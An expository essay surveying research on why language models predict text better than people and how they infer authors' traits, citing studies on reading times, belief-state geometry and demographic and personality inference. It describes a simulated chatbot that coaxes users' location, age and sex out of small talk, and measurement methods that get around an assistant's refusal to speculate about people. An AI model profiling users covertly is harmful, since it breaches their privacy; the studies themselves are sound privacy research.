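Ordinary text repeats names and topics, though not whole passages. The linguist Kenneth Church put the rule in the title of a 2000 paper, which Oh and Linzen cite: the chance of two Noriegas is closer to p/2 than p². Here p is the chance that a document mentions Noriega at all. If p is one in a thousand and mentions were independent, about one document in a million would mention him twice. The true figure is closer to one in two thousand. A model whose context covers a whole novel can use this regularity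 for every minor character, including those a reader has forgotten.

Memory probably explains little of the models' lead in the web games, though. In the pair game, the short prompt stayed on screen while players answered, so they didn't have to remember it.

A good memory may also help a model keep more than one interpretation of a sentence open. In "The old man the boat", most readers take "the old man" as a noun phrase and get stuck at the second "the", because "man" turns out to be a verb. Models show only mild difficulty at such points, and Oh and Linzen suspect this is because the models can consider several structures at once.

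The models' use of repetition, like their use of facts, is easy to describe. The whole rule is to expect whatever followed the current word last time, and people could follow it with the text in front of them. Researchers have even located components in the models that carry it out.

### Many weak patterns, weighed together

Suppose a model has narrowed the next token down to two candidates that look equally likely, so its expected loss is 1 bit. It then detects a feature of the text that favors one of them by odds of 1.1 to 1. The probabilities become 52.4 and 47.6 percent, and the expected loss falls by less than two thousandths of a bit. A person would be right to ignore a feature like that. But if twenty independent features of this strength favor the same candidate, the odds multiply to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1. That candidate's probability rises to 87 percent, and the expected loss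 falls to 0.56 bits, a reduction over 250 times as large as the one from a single feature.

To benefit from such features, a predictor has to notice them, weight each one about right and express the result precisely. People are at a disadvantage at every step. In the pair game, the closest options to 50 percent were 40 and 60. An answer of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, so a player who had noticed one feature worth 1.1 to 1 couldn't report it. The test with coarser answer scales suggests that players didn't have much more detail of this kind to report anyway.

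People also seem to predict in less detail than models do. Oh and Linzen describe human predictions as broad and based on meaning. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born still expects a city, and finds a plausible city's name easier to process even if it is the wrong city. Training pushes a model toward the exact word, since log loss gives no credit for a near synonym. Flattening a model's probabilities, which narrows the gap between the likeliest words and the rest, makes them match human reading data better.

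An older comparison, *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020), found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Three neural models gave too little probability to the words people guessed, especially content words. This did not necessarily make the models worse at predicting text, because people's most common guesses are usually wrong.

This part of the advantage has the least evidence behind it. Shlegeris and colleagues propose it to explain their result, but none of their experiments isolates it. As the whole-word comparison suggested, some of the lead may instead come from tokenization or from knowing how often rare names occur, which would be tedious to write out in a table but not hard to understand.

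Still, an advantage that comes from weighing weak patterns would be the hardest to explain in words. A person could state any one of the twenty features in the example once someone had pointed it out. But an account of thousands of such features, with a weight for each and exceptions that depend on context, might be accurate without helping a reader understand the prediction.

### Why better predictors stopped matching readers

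Much of the argument about knowledge and memory relies on reading times, which are shorter for predictable words. Researchers record how long a reader's eyes stay on each word, or measure the time between key presses when each press reveals the next word. They use the language model to compute each word's surprisal, which is the model's log loss on that word.

Oh and Schuler used key-press data from 181 people reading ten stories, and eye movements from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. They first fitted a baseline, a statistical model that estimates reading time from simple properties such as the word's length and its position in the sentence. Then they added a language model's surprisal and measured how much more probable the recorded times became:

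fit = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood of the baseline

A value of zero would mean that the language model added no predictive power beyond word length and the other simple properties. A high value requires the model to assign low probability to the words where readers slow down, which is different from predicting the next word accurately.

In the earlier studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the reverse. Oh and Schuler tested models with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. In each family, every step up in size made the fit worse. The larger models predicted nouns and adjectives so well that the statistical model of reading times underestimated how long people took to read these words.

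Both sets of findings can be right, because models' fit to human reading times first improves and then declines. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the size of the models and the amount of training, and found that most models of contemporary size reached their best fit after about two billion tokens. That is about twenty times the child's 100 million words, but a tiny fraction of what current models process. They attribute the decline mainly to the amount of training data.

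Oh and Linzen take the decline as a sign that models now predict text better than readers do. Their account predicts that limiting a model's access to earlier words will improve the fit, and they point to studies that found this. They also cite an exception, Thamma and Heilbron (2025), who found that a human-like fading memory made the fit worse.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation. They propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about how often short sequences of words occur in a large collection of text. An n-gram model predicts words from these counts. The two-word version, for example, uses only the current word to predict the next. On their account, a language model fits reading times best at the stage of training when its predictions most resemble those of an n-gram model.

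They first compared the counts themselves, taken from six text collections of up to trillions of tokens, with the average reading times of 470 people. For this test, they measured fit as the correlation between surprisal and reading time, without a baseline. Single-word and two-word counts generally fit best, and counts of three-, four- and five-word sequences fit progressively worse. They then followed ten neural models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. The more closely a model's surprisal tracked two-word counts, the better it tracked the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. The two degrees of fit had a correlation of 0.99 on the data from the 470 readers and 0.97 on a second data set, in which 14 people read a novel. Two other families of models showed the same general pattern.

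Michaelov and Levy explain this by the speed of reading. The eyes usually leave a word in less than a quarter of a second, and the brain needs more than a tenth of a second to prepare the movement. So the brain often has to start preparing before working out how the previous word fits into the sentence. Any prediction that affects the movement therefore has to be quick and shallow.

If Michaelov and Levy are right, the reversal is weaker evidence of superhuman prediction than Oh and Linzen take it to be. Reading times could diverge from a powerful model's probabilities even if the reader's brain formed excellent predictions a moment later. They cite research in which more powerful models better match some other measures of language processing, including a brain response called the N400. They don't claim that short sequences account for everything in reading, or that people make no use of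 richer patterns. The best-fitting neural models also did slightly better than the raw counts, for reasons that are still unclear.

### How much each part contributes

None of these studies measures how much of the models' lead comes from knowledge, from memory or from weighing weak patterns. The closest measurement is the increase in GPT-2 small's perplexity after its attention was biased, but that experiment compares the model with an impaired copy of itself, not with people. In a 2025 preprint of their article, Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account "observational and preliminary", because most of the reading data come from ordinary texts that don't vary what readers know or have to remember.

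Two proposed experiments could help separate the effects of factual knowledge and memory on the models' advantage. In one, people would read sentences about real people and places, then fill in a questionnaire about which facts they already knew. In the other, they would read texts that require them to recall a short list or a character's name, while the researchers varied the length of the list and the amount of text in between. Isolating the effect of weak patterns would require a further comparison, in which people had the relevant facts and all the earlier text in view and had practiced expressing small differences in probability.

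Even then, the shares might not add up to the whole advantage. When "Carrington" appears for the second time, a model can predict it from knowledge of astronomy or by copying the first mention. Removing either ability alone would change the prediction very little, so both would look unimportant.

As Shlegeris and colleagues argue, the models' lead suggests that a model has information about a text that the people examining it lack. But much of that information could be facts that a researcher could look up and repetitions they could find by scrolling back. Better prediction therefore doesn't show, by itself, that a model has learned something human language can't describe. Showing that would require evidence about the part of the lead that remains when people have the same facts and the same text in front of them, and existing experiments don't establish how large that part is.

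## Why predicting text leads a model to infer its author

A writer's age, education or native language often appears nowhere in the text, yet it affects which words come next. A model trained only to predict text can therefore lower its loss by estimating who is writing, an ability informally called truesight. The preceding few words usually matter far more than the author for predicting the next token, so the LessWrong forum post *Truesight*, which proposes a way to measure this ability, probably overstates in claiming that who is writing is the strongest predictor. Knowing the author still helps, and probability theory gives an exact measure of how much.

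### A sum over possible authors

Take a text that could be by a British or an American writer, at a point where the next word is either "colour" or "color". Imagine that British writers choose "colour" 90 percent of the time and American writers 10 percent. A predictor that doesn't know the writer's nationality should average over the possibilities:

p(next token | text) = sum over authors a of p(a | text) × p(next token | a, text)

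The vertical bar means "given", and an "author" can be an individual or a type of writer. If both nationalities are equally likely, the probability of "colour" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If "lorry" and "whilst" earlier in the text have raised the probability of a British writer to 0.9, the probability of "colour" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Each new token also changes the estimate of the author. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of one author over another by the ratio of their probabilities of writing that token. Here, a single "colour" multiplies the odds that the writer is British by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

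The sum holds for any text and any way of sorting authors. A model whose probabilities are correct must match it, whether or not the model lists authors and adds up their contributions, so its predictions have to shift as evidence about the author comes in. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, apply the same formula to training text as a whole, which they treat as a mixture of many separate sources. On their account, a model's loss falls over a document partly because the context narrows down the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude.

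### What it is worth to know the author

Suppose someone tells the predictor who the author is. The loss on a token x changes from −log₂ p(x) to −log₂ p(x | a), so the saving is the logarithm of p(x | a)/p(x). Averaged over all authors and tokens, it is the mutual information between the author A and the next token X:

I(A; X) = sum over a and x of p(a, x) × log₂ [p(x | a) / p(x)]

Every probability here is also conditional on the text so far. No predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities, so this is the most that knowing the author can reduce an ideal predictor's average loss. The reduction is zero if all the possible authors would continue the text the same way.

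In the spelling example, a predictor without information about the writer's nationality has an expected loss of 1 bit, and one given the nationality has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. The mutual information between nationality and spelling is therefore 0.53 bits. A predictor that assigns 90 percent probability to one nationality, based on earlier words, has an expected loss of 0.68 bits. This inference reduces its expected loss by 0.32 bits, and giving it the actual nationality would save only another 0.21 bits.

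A low loss isn't enough to show that a model has inferred much about a writer. Someone who pastes in standard legal clauses is easy to predict, whoever they are. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum post, found that GPT-3.5 could guess the sex of dating-site users from their essays with 86 percent accuracy. The post suggests measuring a model's understanding of a user by how low its loss is on the user's words. A better measure would be how much lower that loss is than the loss of a predictor with no information about the author.

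### Forty cues too weak to notice

A cue is a feature of a text that changes the probability that its author has some trait. Spelling is an obvious cue, but most cues are much weaker. For example, forty cues might each occur 12 times per 1,000 words in one group's writing and 10 times in another's. A 300-word text would then contain each cue 3.6 times on average if its author belonged to the first group and 3.0 times if its author belonged to the second, a difference no reader would notice.

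If the writer belongs to the first group, the average evidence from one cue at one word is

0.012 × log₂(0.012/0.010) + 0.988 × log₂(0.988/0.990) ≈ 0.000274 bits

The second term accounts for the absence of a cue, which is also slight evidence, but for the second group. If the cues are independent, their evidence adds up, so forty cues over 300 words give 40 × 300 × 0.000274, or about 3.3 bits. That corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 for the correct group.

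This is an average, and in roughly one text in seven, the forty cues together would favor the wrong group. Real cues are also correlated, which lowers the total. A formal writer tends to use many formal words, so the tenth adds less evidence than the first. If the forty cues came in twenty pairs that always occurred together, the evidence would drop to 1.6 bits, or odds of about 3 to 1. A predictor that still counted all forty cues separately would be overconfident.

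Using these cues improves the prediction of any one word only slightly. If the groups are equally common, a predictor that ignores the writer's group should expect each cue 11 times per 1,000 words. Knowing the group would change that rate to 12 or 10 and reduce the loss by about 0.0027 bits per word for all forty cues together. But over a 3,000-word document, a predictor that always used the average rate would lose about 8 bits compared with one that had been told the group. An ideal predictor that updated its estimate as it read would lose at most 1 bit, because identifying one of two equally likely groups takes one bit. Inferring the group would therefore reduce the loss by about 7 bits on this document, and by similar amounts on every other document of that length. This calculation doesn't show whether a real network learns to collect such faint evidence, which depends on its size and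 training.

With more than two possible sources, the inference takes longer. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with its own bias. When the flips came from a fair coin, the expected loss rose before falling, because the first few flips suggested a biased coin. An unusual author could mislead a predictor in the same way. For a very large number of coins, the researchers derived that the remaining excess loss halves each time the sequence doubles in length, and the trained networks approached this rate.

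### A network that learned who was writing

These calculations describe an ideal predictor. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that real language models approximate one. He claims that they sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author. He trained a small recurrent network, an older type of neural network, on 10,000 of these articles without labels showing who wrote them.

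He then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). The probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the activations at the fifth token, which may be the best possible score. If the two sets don't overlap and each statement is one token, an author who believes everything will choose the first five statements from a single set one time in sixteen, and no reader could then recognize the type. Since a third of the authors are of this type, even a perfect reader would misidentify about 2 percent of authors.

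The representation also affected the network's output. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for articles by the first type of author, 89 percent of its samples matched that type's beliefs.

Real authors are less tidy, but Andreas cites a similar result on real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favorable, and predicted this for film reviews with 92 percent accuracy. Setting the unit to a high or low value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. Knowing whether the writer liked the product helps predict nearly everything else in a review, so it makes sense that training produced a unit for it. Andreas describes results like this as capturing narrow slices of an author's mental state, not a general model of the person.

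### Belief states in small transformers

An author's state of mind changes as they write, so an ideal predictor has to track both who is writing and what they are currently doing. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of tracking with hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens, and the observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

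One of their example machines emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random one. If another 1 follows, the first must have been fixed and the second random, so the next digit is certain to be 0. The observer has to infer the machine's position in the cycle to predict the digits, although the machine produces them without any such inference.

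Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines and compared the transformers' activations with the correct belief states. For a machine with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Using linear regression, they found the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the network's 64 final-layer activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

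In a second machine, different belief states could imply the same probabilities for the next token, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the correct belief states with an R² of 0.95 (the share of variation explained), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The researchers found this representation only when they combined the activations of all layers. Keeping such distinctions may help the model predict later tokens. A British and an American writer might be equally likely to continue "The" with "weather", but they spell "colour" differently.

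Shai and colleagues suggest that the users in a model's training data could be treated as separate components of one large hidden machine, but they did not test this. Their machines had three to five states and two or three tokens. They also did not show how the networks update their belief states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question by describing a constrained form of the update that attention can carry out.

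### Many traits, larger models and ordinary prose

Ten traits with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations, and a belief state over all of them would need 59,048 dimensions. If the beliefs about the traits are independent, 20 dimensions are enough, two per trait, though traits such as age and education are not independent. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) found that small transformers save dimensions this way, by representing independent hidden factors in separate subspaces. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to simulated agents that respond to each other, as people do in a conversation. The researchers could replace the network's estimate of one agent's state by altering the activations, and the network's predictions changed almost exactly as they should. This did not work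 for every process they tried.

All these networks had trained on the artificial data itself. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Most of the 40 were new designs, so the language models were unlikely to have seen their output in training. With 15,000 letters of context, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief state into the activations moved the predictions toward the ones that state implied, while inserting a random one didn't.

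*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid an artificial variable in ordinary-looking text rather than strings of letters. While a Gemma model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, switching to a neighboring direction about every twenty tokens. He then trained a small transformer on the resulting text. A probe on this transformer identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 12.5 percent, and an ideal observer that knew exactly how each direction affected the writing achieved 76.2 percent. Jerpelea estimates that each token gave 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about the direction. The forty cues in the example above give around a tenth as much, 0.011 bits per word, but an author stays the same for a whole document, so the evidence has longer to add up.

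Jerpelea's transformer learned to track a hidden cause of realistic text, but that cause was deliberately added and made to affect every token. Researchers have only begun to search for similar structures that arise without a deliberately added cause. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for them in large pretrained models and calls its results preliminary.

### What training does not guarantee

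Training rewards a model for information about an author only if the information improves prediction. There is no reward for inferring a trait that leaves no trace in the wording, such as, presumably, blood type, or one that is redundant with what the model already has. If a text is clearly from a forum for engineers, learning that the writer is an engineer may hardly change the model's prediction of the next word. The categories that predict best also need not match those on a census form, so a model might distinguish writers very well by categories that nobody has named.

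A model can also use a cue without estimating anything about the author. After one "colour", a copying mechanism like the induction heads in GPT-2 is enough to predict the next. Even if "colour" makes "lorry" more likely, the model may have learned only that the two words tend to occur in the same documents. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on a few recent tokens could have predicted about as well as the models did in their tests, so they also examined the models' activations.

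A model needs fewer connections to predict cues from one another if it uses a shared estimate of the writer's group. Linking each of forty cues directly to every other takes 1,560 connections, while linking them all to and from a single estimate takes 80. *Truesight* makes a similar point about compression, that the shortest description of a text probably includes a description of its author. It is therefore plausible that training leads a model to infer authors, but a network with spare capacity could store many of the direct links anyway.

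Finally, developers may have trained an assistant not to speculate about people's personal characteristics, so a refusal is little evidence of what the underlying model could infer. *Truesight* recommends making the model choose from a fixed list of answers, or reading the probabilities it gives to each one. Both methods get around a refusal, but they measure how the model answers a question about the author, and can't show whether it was already using the same information to predict the text.

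## Inferring demographic traits, personality and mental states

Researchers have directly tested whether language models can infer an author's traits by asking them for the author's sex, age, income, personality or mood, usually after giving them a few hundred words by that person. The source of the answer key limits what the results can show. Suppose readers judge the sex of 100 authors, get 90 right, and their judgments are used as the key. A model that is right about all 100 authors then scores 90 percent, while a model that repeats all the readers' mistakes scores 100. To show that a model beats human readers, researchers need a key from another source, normally the authors themselves, and must give people the same texts.

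### Answer keys written by readers

Few collections of online text come with reliable facts about the people who wrote them, so Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, labelled 520 Reddit profiles themselves. The profiles contained 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two members of the team read the profiles and looked for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth. They recorded each trait they could infer and rated their certainty and the difficulty of the inference from 1 to 5. They could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases. The test used the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

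Nine models received only the comments and their dates, with instructions to reason step by step and give three guesses for each trait. GPT-4, the strongest of them, matched the label with its first guess 85.5 percent of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2 percent of the time. Its first guess was right for 98 percent of the labels on sex and 86 percent of those on location, but only 63 percent of those on income. Size improved accuracy, from 51 percent overall for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66 percent for the largest.

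Many of these inferences combine a small clue with general knowledge. In one comment, the writer complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver. In another example, which the researchers made up to resemble their real data, a 23-year-old in Switzerland mentions having had to do "RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male.

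The human labeling took about 112 hours, while GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost roughly $2,250, so Staab and colleagues describe the model as about 240 times as fast and 100 times as cheap. They ran eight requests at a time, so each stream was about 30 times as fast as a person. The difference in cost matters for privacy even if people are more accurate, because hiring readers to profile a million strangers would be too expensive.

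The test can show at most that GPT-4 was nearly as accurate as the human readers who labeled the data. A second reader checked about a quarter of the data, and the two readers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90 percent. GPT-4 scored 85.5 percent, even though the readers had the forum names and a search engine. On the 222 labels that both readers supported, its score rose to 92.7 percent, so some of its apparent mistakes probably came from doubtful labels.

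The answer key also leaves out most of the cases in which a model could have outdone the readers. Eight traits for 520 people make 4,160 possible questions, and the 1,066 labels cover 26 percent of them. For most of the others, the readers had found nothing they could use. The score would be the same whether a model answered many of the unlabeled questions correctly or made confident mistakes on all of them. The study's best evidence that GPT-4 had an advantage over people comes from 51 labels that the readers could work out only from the name of a forum, such as one for Houston. GPT-4 inferred many of these from the comments alone, so it needed less information than the readers, but these were still answers that the readers had found.

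Staab and colleagues also tested how much these inferences depended on facts stated outright. They ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that blanked out names, places, organizations, dates, ages and numbers but left other clues, such as local slang. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 percent. Across all the affected traits, accuracy fell by 41 points for the easiest labels but by only 14 points, from 78 to 64 percent, for labels of medium difficulty.

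### Answer keys written by software

Real profiles are private, so some researchers use invented ones. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that tries to draw out a user's location, age and sex through innocent small talk. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had made-up profiles and instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot's first guesses were right 59 percent of the time. Researchers know the right answers for an invented profile, but the text contains only the cues that a model associates with that sort of person, and a real person with the same traits may write very differently.

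In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments that a language model had written for fictional people. Each comment was meant to reveal exactly one of eight traits, and participants rated how likely it was that someone could infer each trait. Half the score depended on spotting the trait that could be inferred and half on ruling out the other seven, so answering "likely" to everything or "unlikely" to everything would score 0.5. Participants did only a little better than chance. They then tried to rewrite the comments to hide the trait and succeeded 28 percent of the time, less often than ChatGPT did.

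This is stronger evidence about awareness than about skill at reading strangers, because participants didn't have to guess the trait itself. Someone might not think of a remark about traffic as revealing, yet place the commuter in Melbourne at once if asked where the writer lived. The study also scored answers against the dataset's list of what each comment revealed, so a participant who noticed a second, unlisted clue lost points.

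In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the words of two podcast speakers and had them score how likely the two were to share a trait. The transcripts came from more than 12,500 speakers, and the answer key came from classifiers that estimated each speaker's sex, age and accent from the recording. The researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. Random scores give 0.5. When the two samples came from different episodes, the equal error rate for sex was 0.377 with GPT-5-mini and 0.420 with Llama 3.3. The models also did better than chance on accent but were close to chance on age.

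An error rate of 0.377 is better than it sounds, because judging whether two strangers match is harder than judging one. If a model guessed each speaker's sex separately and was right 75 percent of the time, it would be right about whether the two matched only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The result for age may reflect errors in the labels more than errors by the models. When people listened to a sample of the recordings, their majority judgment agreed with the classifiers on 98 percent of the labels for sex and 88 percent for accent, but only 64 percent for age, so even a model that inferred ages perfectly from the words would have seemed to make many mistakes.

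### Sex, judged from pairs of blog posts

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of a model beating human readers. It uses the Blog Authorship Corpus, a 2006 collection of posts by bloggers who reported their own sex. Earlier researchers had already sorted the corpus using word counts. Each question presents two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asks which is more likely to be the man's. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Five native English speakers with long experience of reading and writing, hired through a freelancing site, were right 60 percent of the time on 100 pairs. A Llama base model was right about 80 percent of the time without being given any correct answers.

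The paper is mainly about how to get such answers out of a base model. The method searches for a set of labels that fit together, using a score with two parts:

score = α × (sum of log p(each label | its text and all the other labeled texts)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Labels predict one another well when they consistently follow an idea the model has already learned, such as how men's and women's posts differ, while random labels don't. The second part penalizes contradictions, such as labeling post A as the man's when the pair appears in one order and post B when it appears in the other. Without it, the search could give every question the same label, which would be easy to predict but useless.

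The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the program picks a question, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the existing labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it can recover from early mistakes, but it does this less often as the search goes on. The model then learns the task from the finished labels.

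This method scored 79.7 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for training on the bloggers' true answers. The small difference suggests that the base model had already learned the distinction in pretraining. The method can't teach a model something new, as Wen and colleagues showed with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing pointed the model to that rule, and it did no better than chance.

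The comparison tested only five human readers, all freelancers, and the paper mentions no practice or feedback for them. A profiler who had studied hundreds of labeled posts might do much better. Luck in the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the gap, however. If we treat the 100 pairs as independent trials, the readers' score of 60 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 50 and 69 percent, which excludes 80 percent.

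It is also unclear whether the 60 percent is the average of the annotators' separate scores or the score of their majority vote. The same annotators scored 53.8 percent on another 48 pairs. No whole number of correct answers out of 48 gives that figure, but 129 out of 240 does, so it is probably the average of five people's separate answers. A majority vote would usually do better. If each of five readers were right 60 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right 68 percent of the time. Real readers share stereotypes and would gain less from voting, but even the full gain would leave them 12 points behind the model.

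The model might also have trained on some of these blogs. Wen and colleagues could not check, because Meta has not released the training text. Having seen a post would reveal its author's sex only if the model had also connected the post with the blogger's profile, which is possible. With these reservations, the experiment is good evidence that a language model can use what it learned in pretraining to infer at least one trait better than ordinary careful readers.

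### Base rates and overconfidence

Many other studies have the authors' own answers but no human readers, so they can show how much a text reveals but not whether a person would have noticed. *Language Models Model Us*, the dating-profile study, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each profile and compared its answers with what OkCupid users had entered about themselves in 2012. It had no human readers either. The baseline predicts from how common each answer is, without using the text.

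| Trait | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 Brier score | Baseline Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 86% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Ethnicity | 82% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Education | 79% | 56% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Sexuality | 67% | 93% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Age (up to 30, or over) | 66% | 53% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Accuracy was similar for sexuality (67 percent) and age (66 percent), but for sexuality it was far worse than using no text at all. According to the table, 93 percent of the users answered "straight", so a program that always guessed "straight" would be right 93 percent of the time. A model that correctly classified 67 percent of straight users and 67 percent of everyone else would, among 100 users, wrongly flag about 31 of the 93 straight ones as gay or bisexual and correctly flag about 5 of the other 7. About one in eight flagged users would be gay or bisexual, compared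 with one in fourteen of all users. The flags would therefore carry some information, but anyone who acted on them would usually be wrong.

The Brier score takes the model's confidence into account. For each possible answer, it squares the difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), then adds up the squares, so lower is better. If a model assigns an 80 percent probability to an author being male, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if he is and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if the author is female. A model that always assigns 50 percent to each scores 0.5. The study used this score instead of log loss because GPT-3.5 sometimes assigned zero probability to the right answer, and one such case makes the log loss infinite.

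When predicting age, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by 13 points on accuracy but had a slightly worse Brier score, because it was too confident when it was wrong. The researchers rescaled its probabilities to match how often its answers were right. This improved the Brier score for sex from 0.27 to 0.17 while accuracy stayed about the same, which shows that GPT-3.5 had ranked the profiles better than its percentages suggested.

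For sexuality, rescaling improved GPT-3.5's score from 0.42 to 0.18, against a baseline of 0.29. That baseline is inconsistent with the figure that 93 percent of users gave one answer. If that figure is right, stating the population shares without reading the text would score about 0.13, which is better than GPT-3.5's rescaled score.

The result for sex is more robust. When the researchers removed profiles containing words that directly indicate the author's sex, accuracy dropped only from 90 to 88 percent. GPT-3.5 was 80 percent accurate on student essays about set topics. The essays were too recent to be in its training data. Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter users, with 100 tweets from each, and it identified their sex correctly 90 percent of the time. The best program in a 2018 competition on similar data reached 82 percent after training specifically for the task.

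Bigger models did not always help. The dating-profile study found no clear improvement from GPT-3.5 to a GPT-4 model released in 2024, unlike the steady gains on the Reddit profiles. One possible reason is that a careful reader had managed to infer every Reddit label, so there was always a clue for a better model to find. Some dating profiles may contain almost no evidence of a trait, in which case a better model would not help.

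In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used a small language model to turn Reddit comments into lists of numbers, then trained simple classifiers on these to predict users' self-declared traits. They report how far the classifiers' F1 score exceeds that of always guessing the more common group, a choice of baseline that can make the result look better. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of users placed in a group who belong there with the share of the group's members the classifier finds. The average improvement was 0.25 for sex, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for the four scales of the Myers-Briggs personality test.

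If two groups are equally common, always guessing the same one gives an F1 of 0.67 for that group and 0 for the other, or 0.33 on average. Tossing a coin gives 0.50, which already counts as an improvement of 0.17. On such data, the figure for sex would mean an F1 of about 0.59 and the figures for personality 0.54 to 0.56, only slightly better than the coin. Agarwalla and Sayer also searched for promising combinations of forum and trait before the final test, so these averages are probably higher than a random selection would give. Some comments also stated the trait outright, since people on financial forums write things like "I'm a single male" when asking for advice. The study supports ranking sex and age above personality, but it gives little idea of how much an ordinary comment reveals.

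### Personality

Most personality research uses the Big Five, a set of scales for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions such as worry and sadness). Researchers usually compare a model's inferences with the person's own answers to a questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-question Big Five questionnaire. The models rated each user's traits from 1 to 5 based on 20 updates at a time, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

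The average correlation with the questionnaires was modest, at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At the midpoint of 0.29, a model would put two randomly chosen users in the right order about 59 percent of the time, assuming bell-shaped scores. Earlier programs trained specifically on Facebook posts averaged 0.37, or about 62 percent of pairs. The models reached much of their accuracy after 20 status updates, and adding more text improved it less and less.

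Peters and Matz compared the models with the users' Facebook friends, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own answers. They conclude that the models are on a par with human observers, but the comparison is rough. Friends' ratings were available for only 68 users, so a single correlation of 0.30 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.51. The friends answered just ten questions each, which makes their ratings less precise. They also knew the users personally, so their ratings don't show what a stranger could infer from the same 200 updates.

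Both models rated women as more conscientious, open and extraverted than men, but the questionnaire answers didn't show these differences. Women did score higher on neuroticism in the questionnaires, which neither model's ratings reflected. Guessing the author's sex and applying a stereotype can't account for the models' accuracy, though, because the correlations between ratings and questionnaire scores were about as strong within each sex as in the whole sample.

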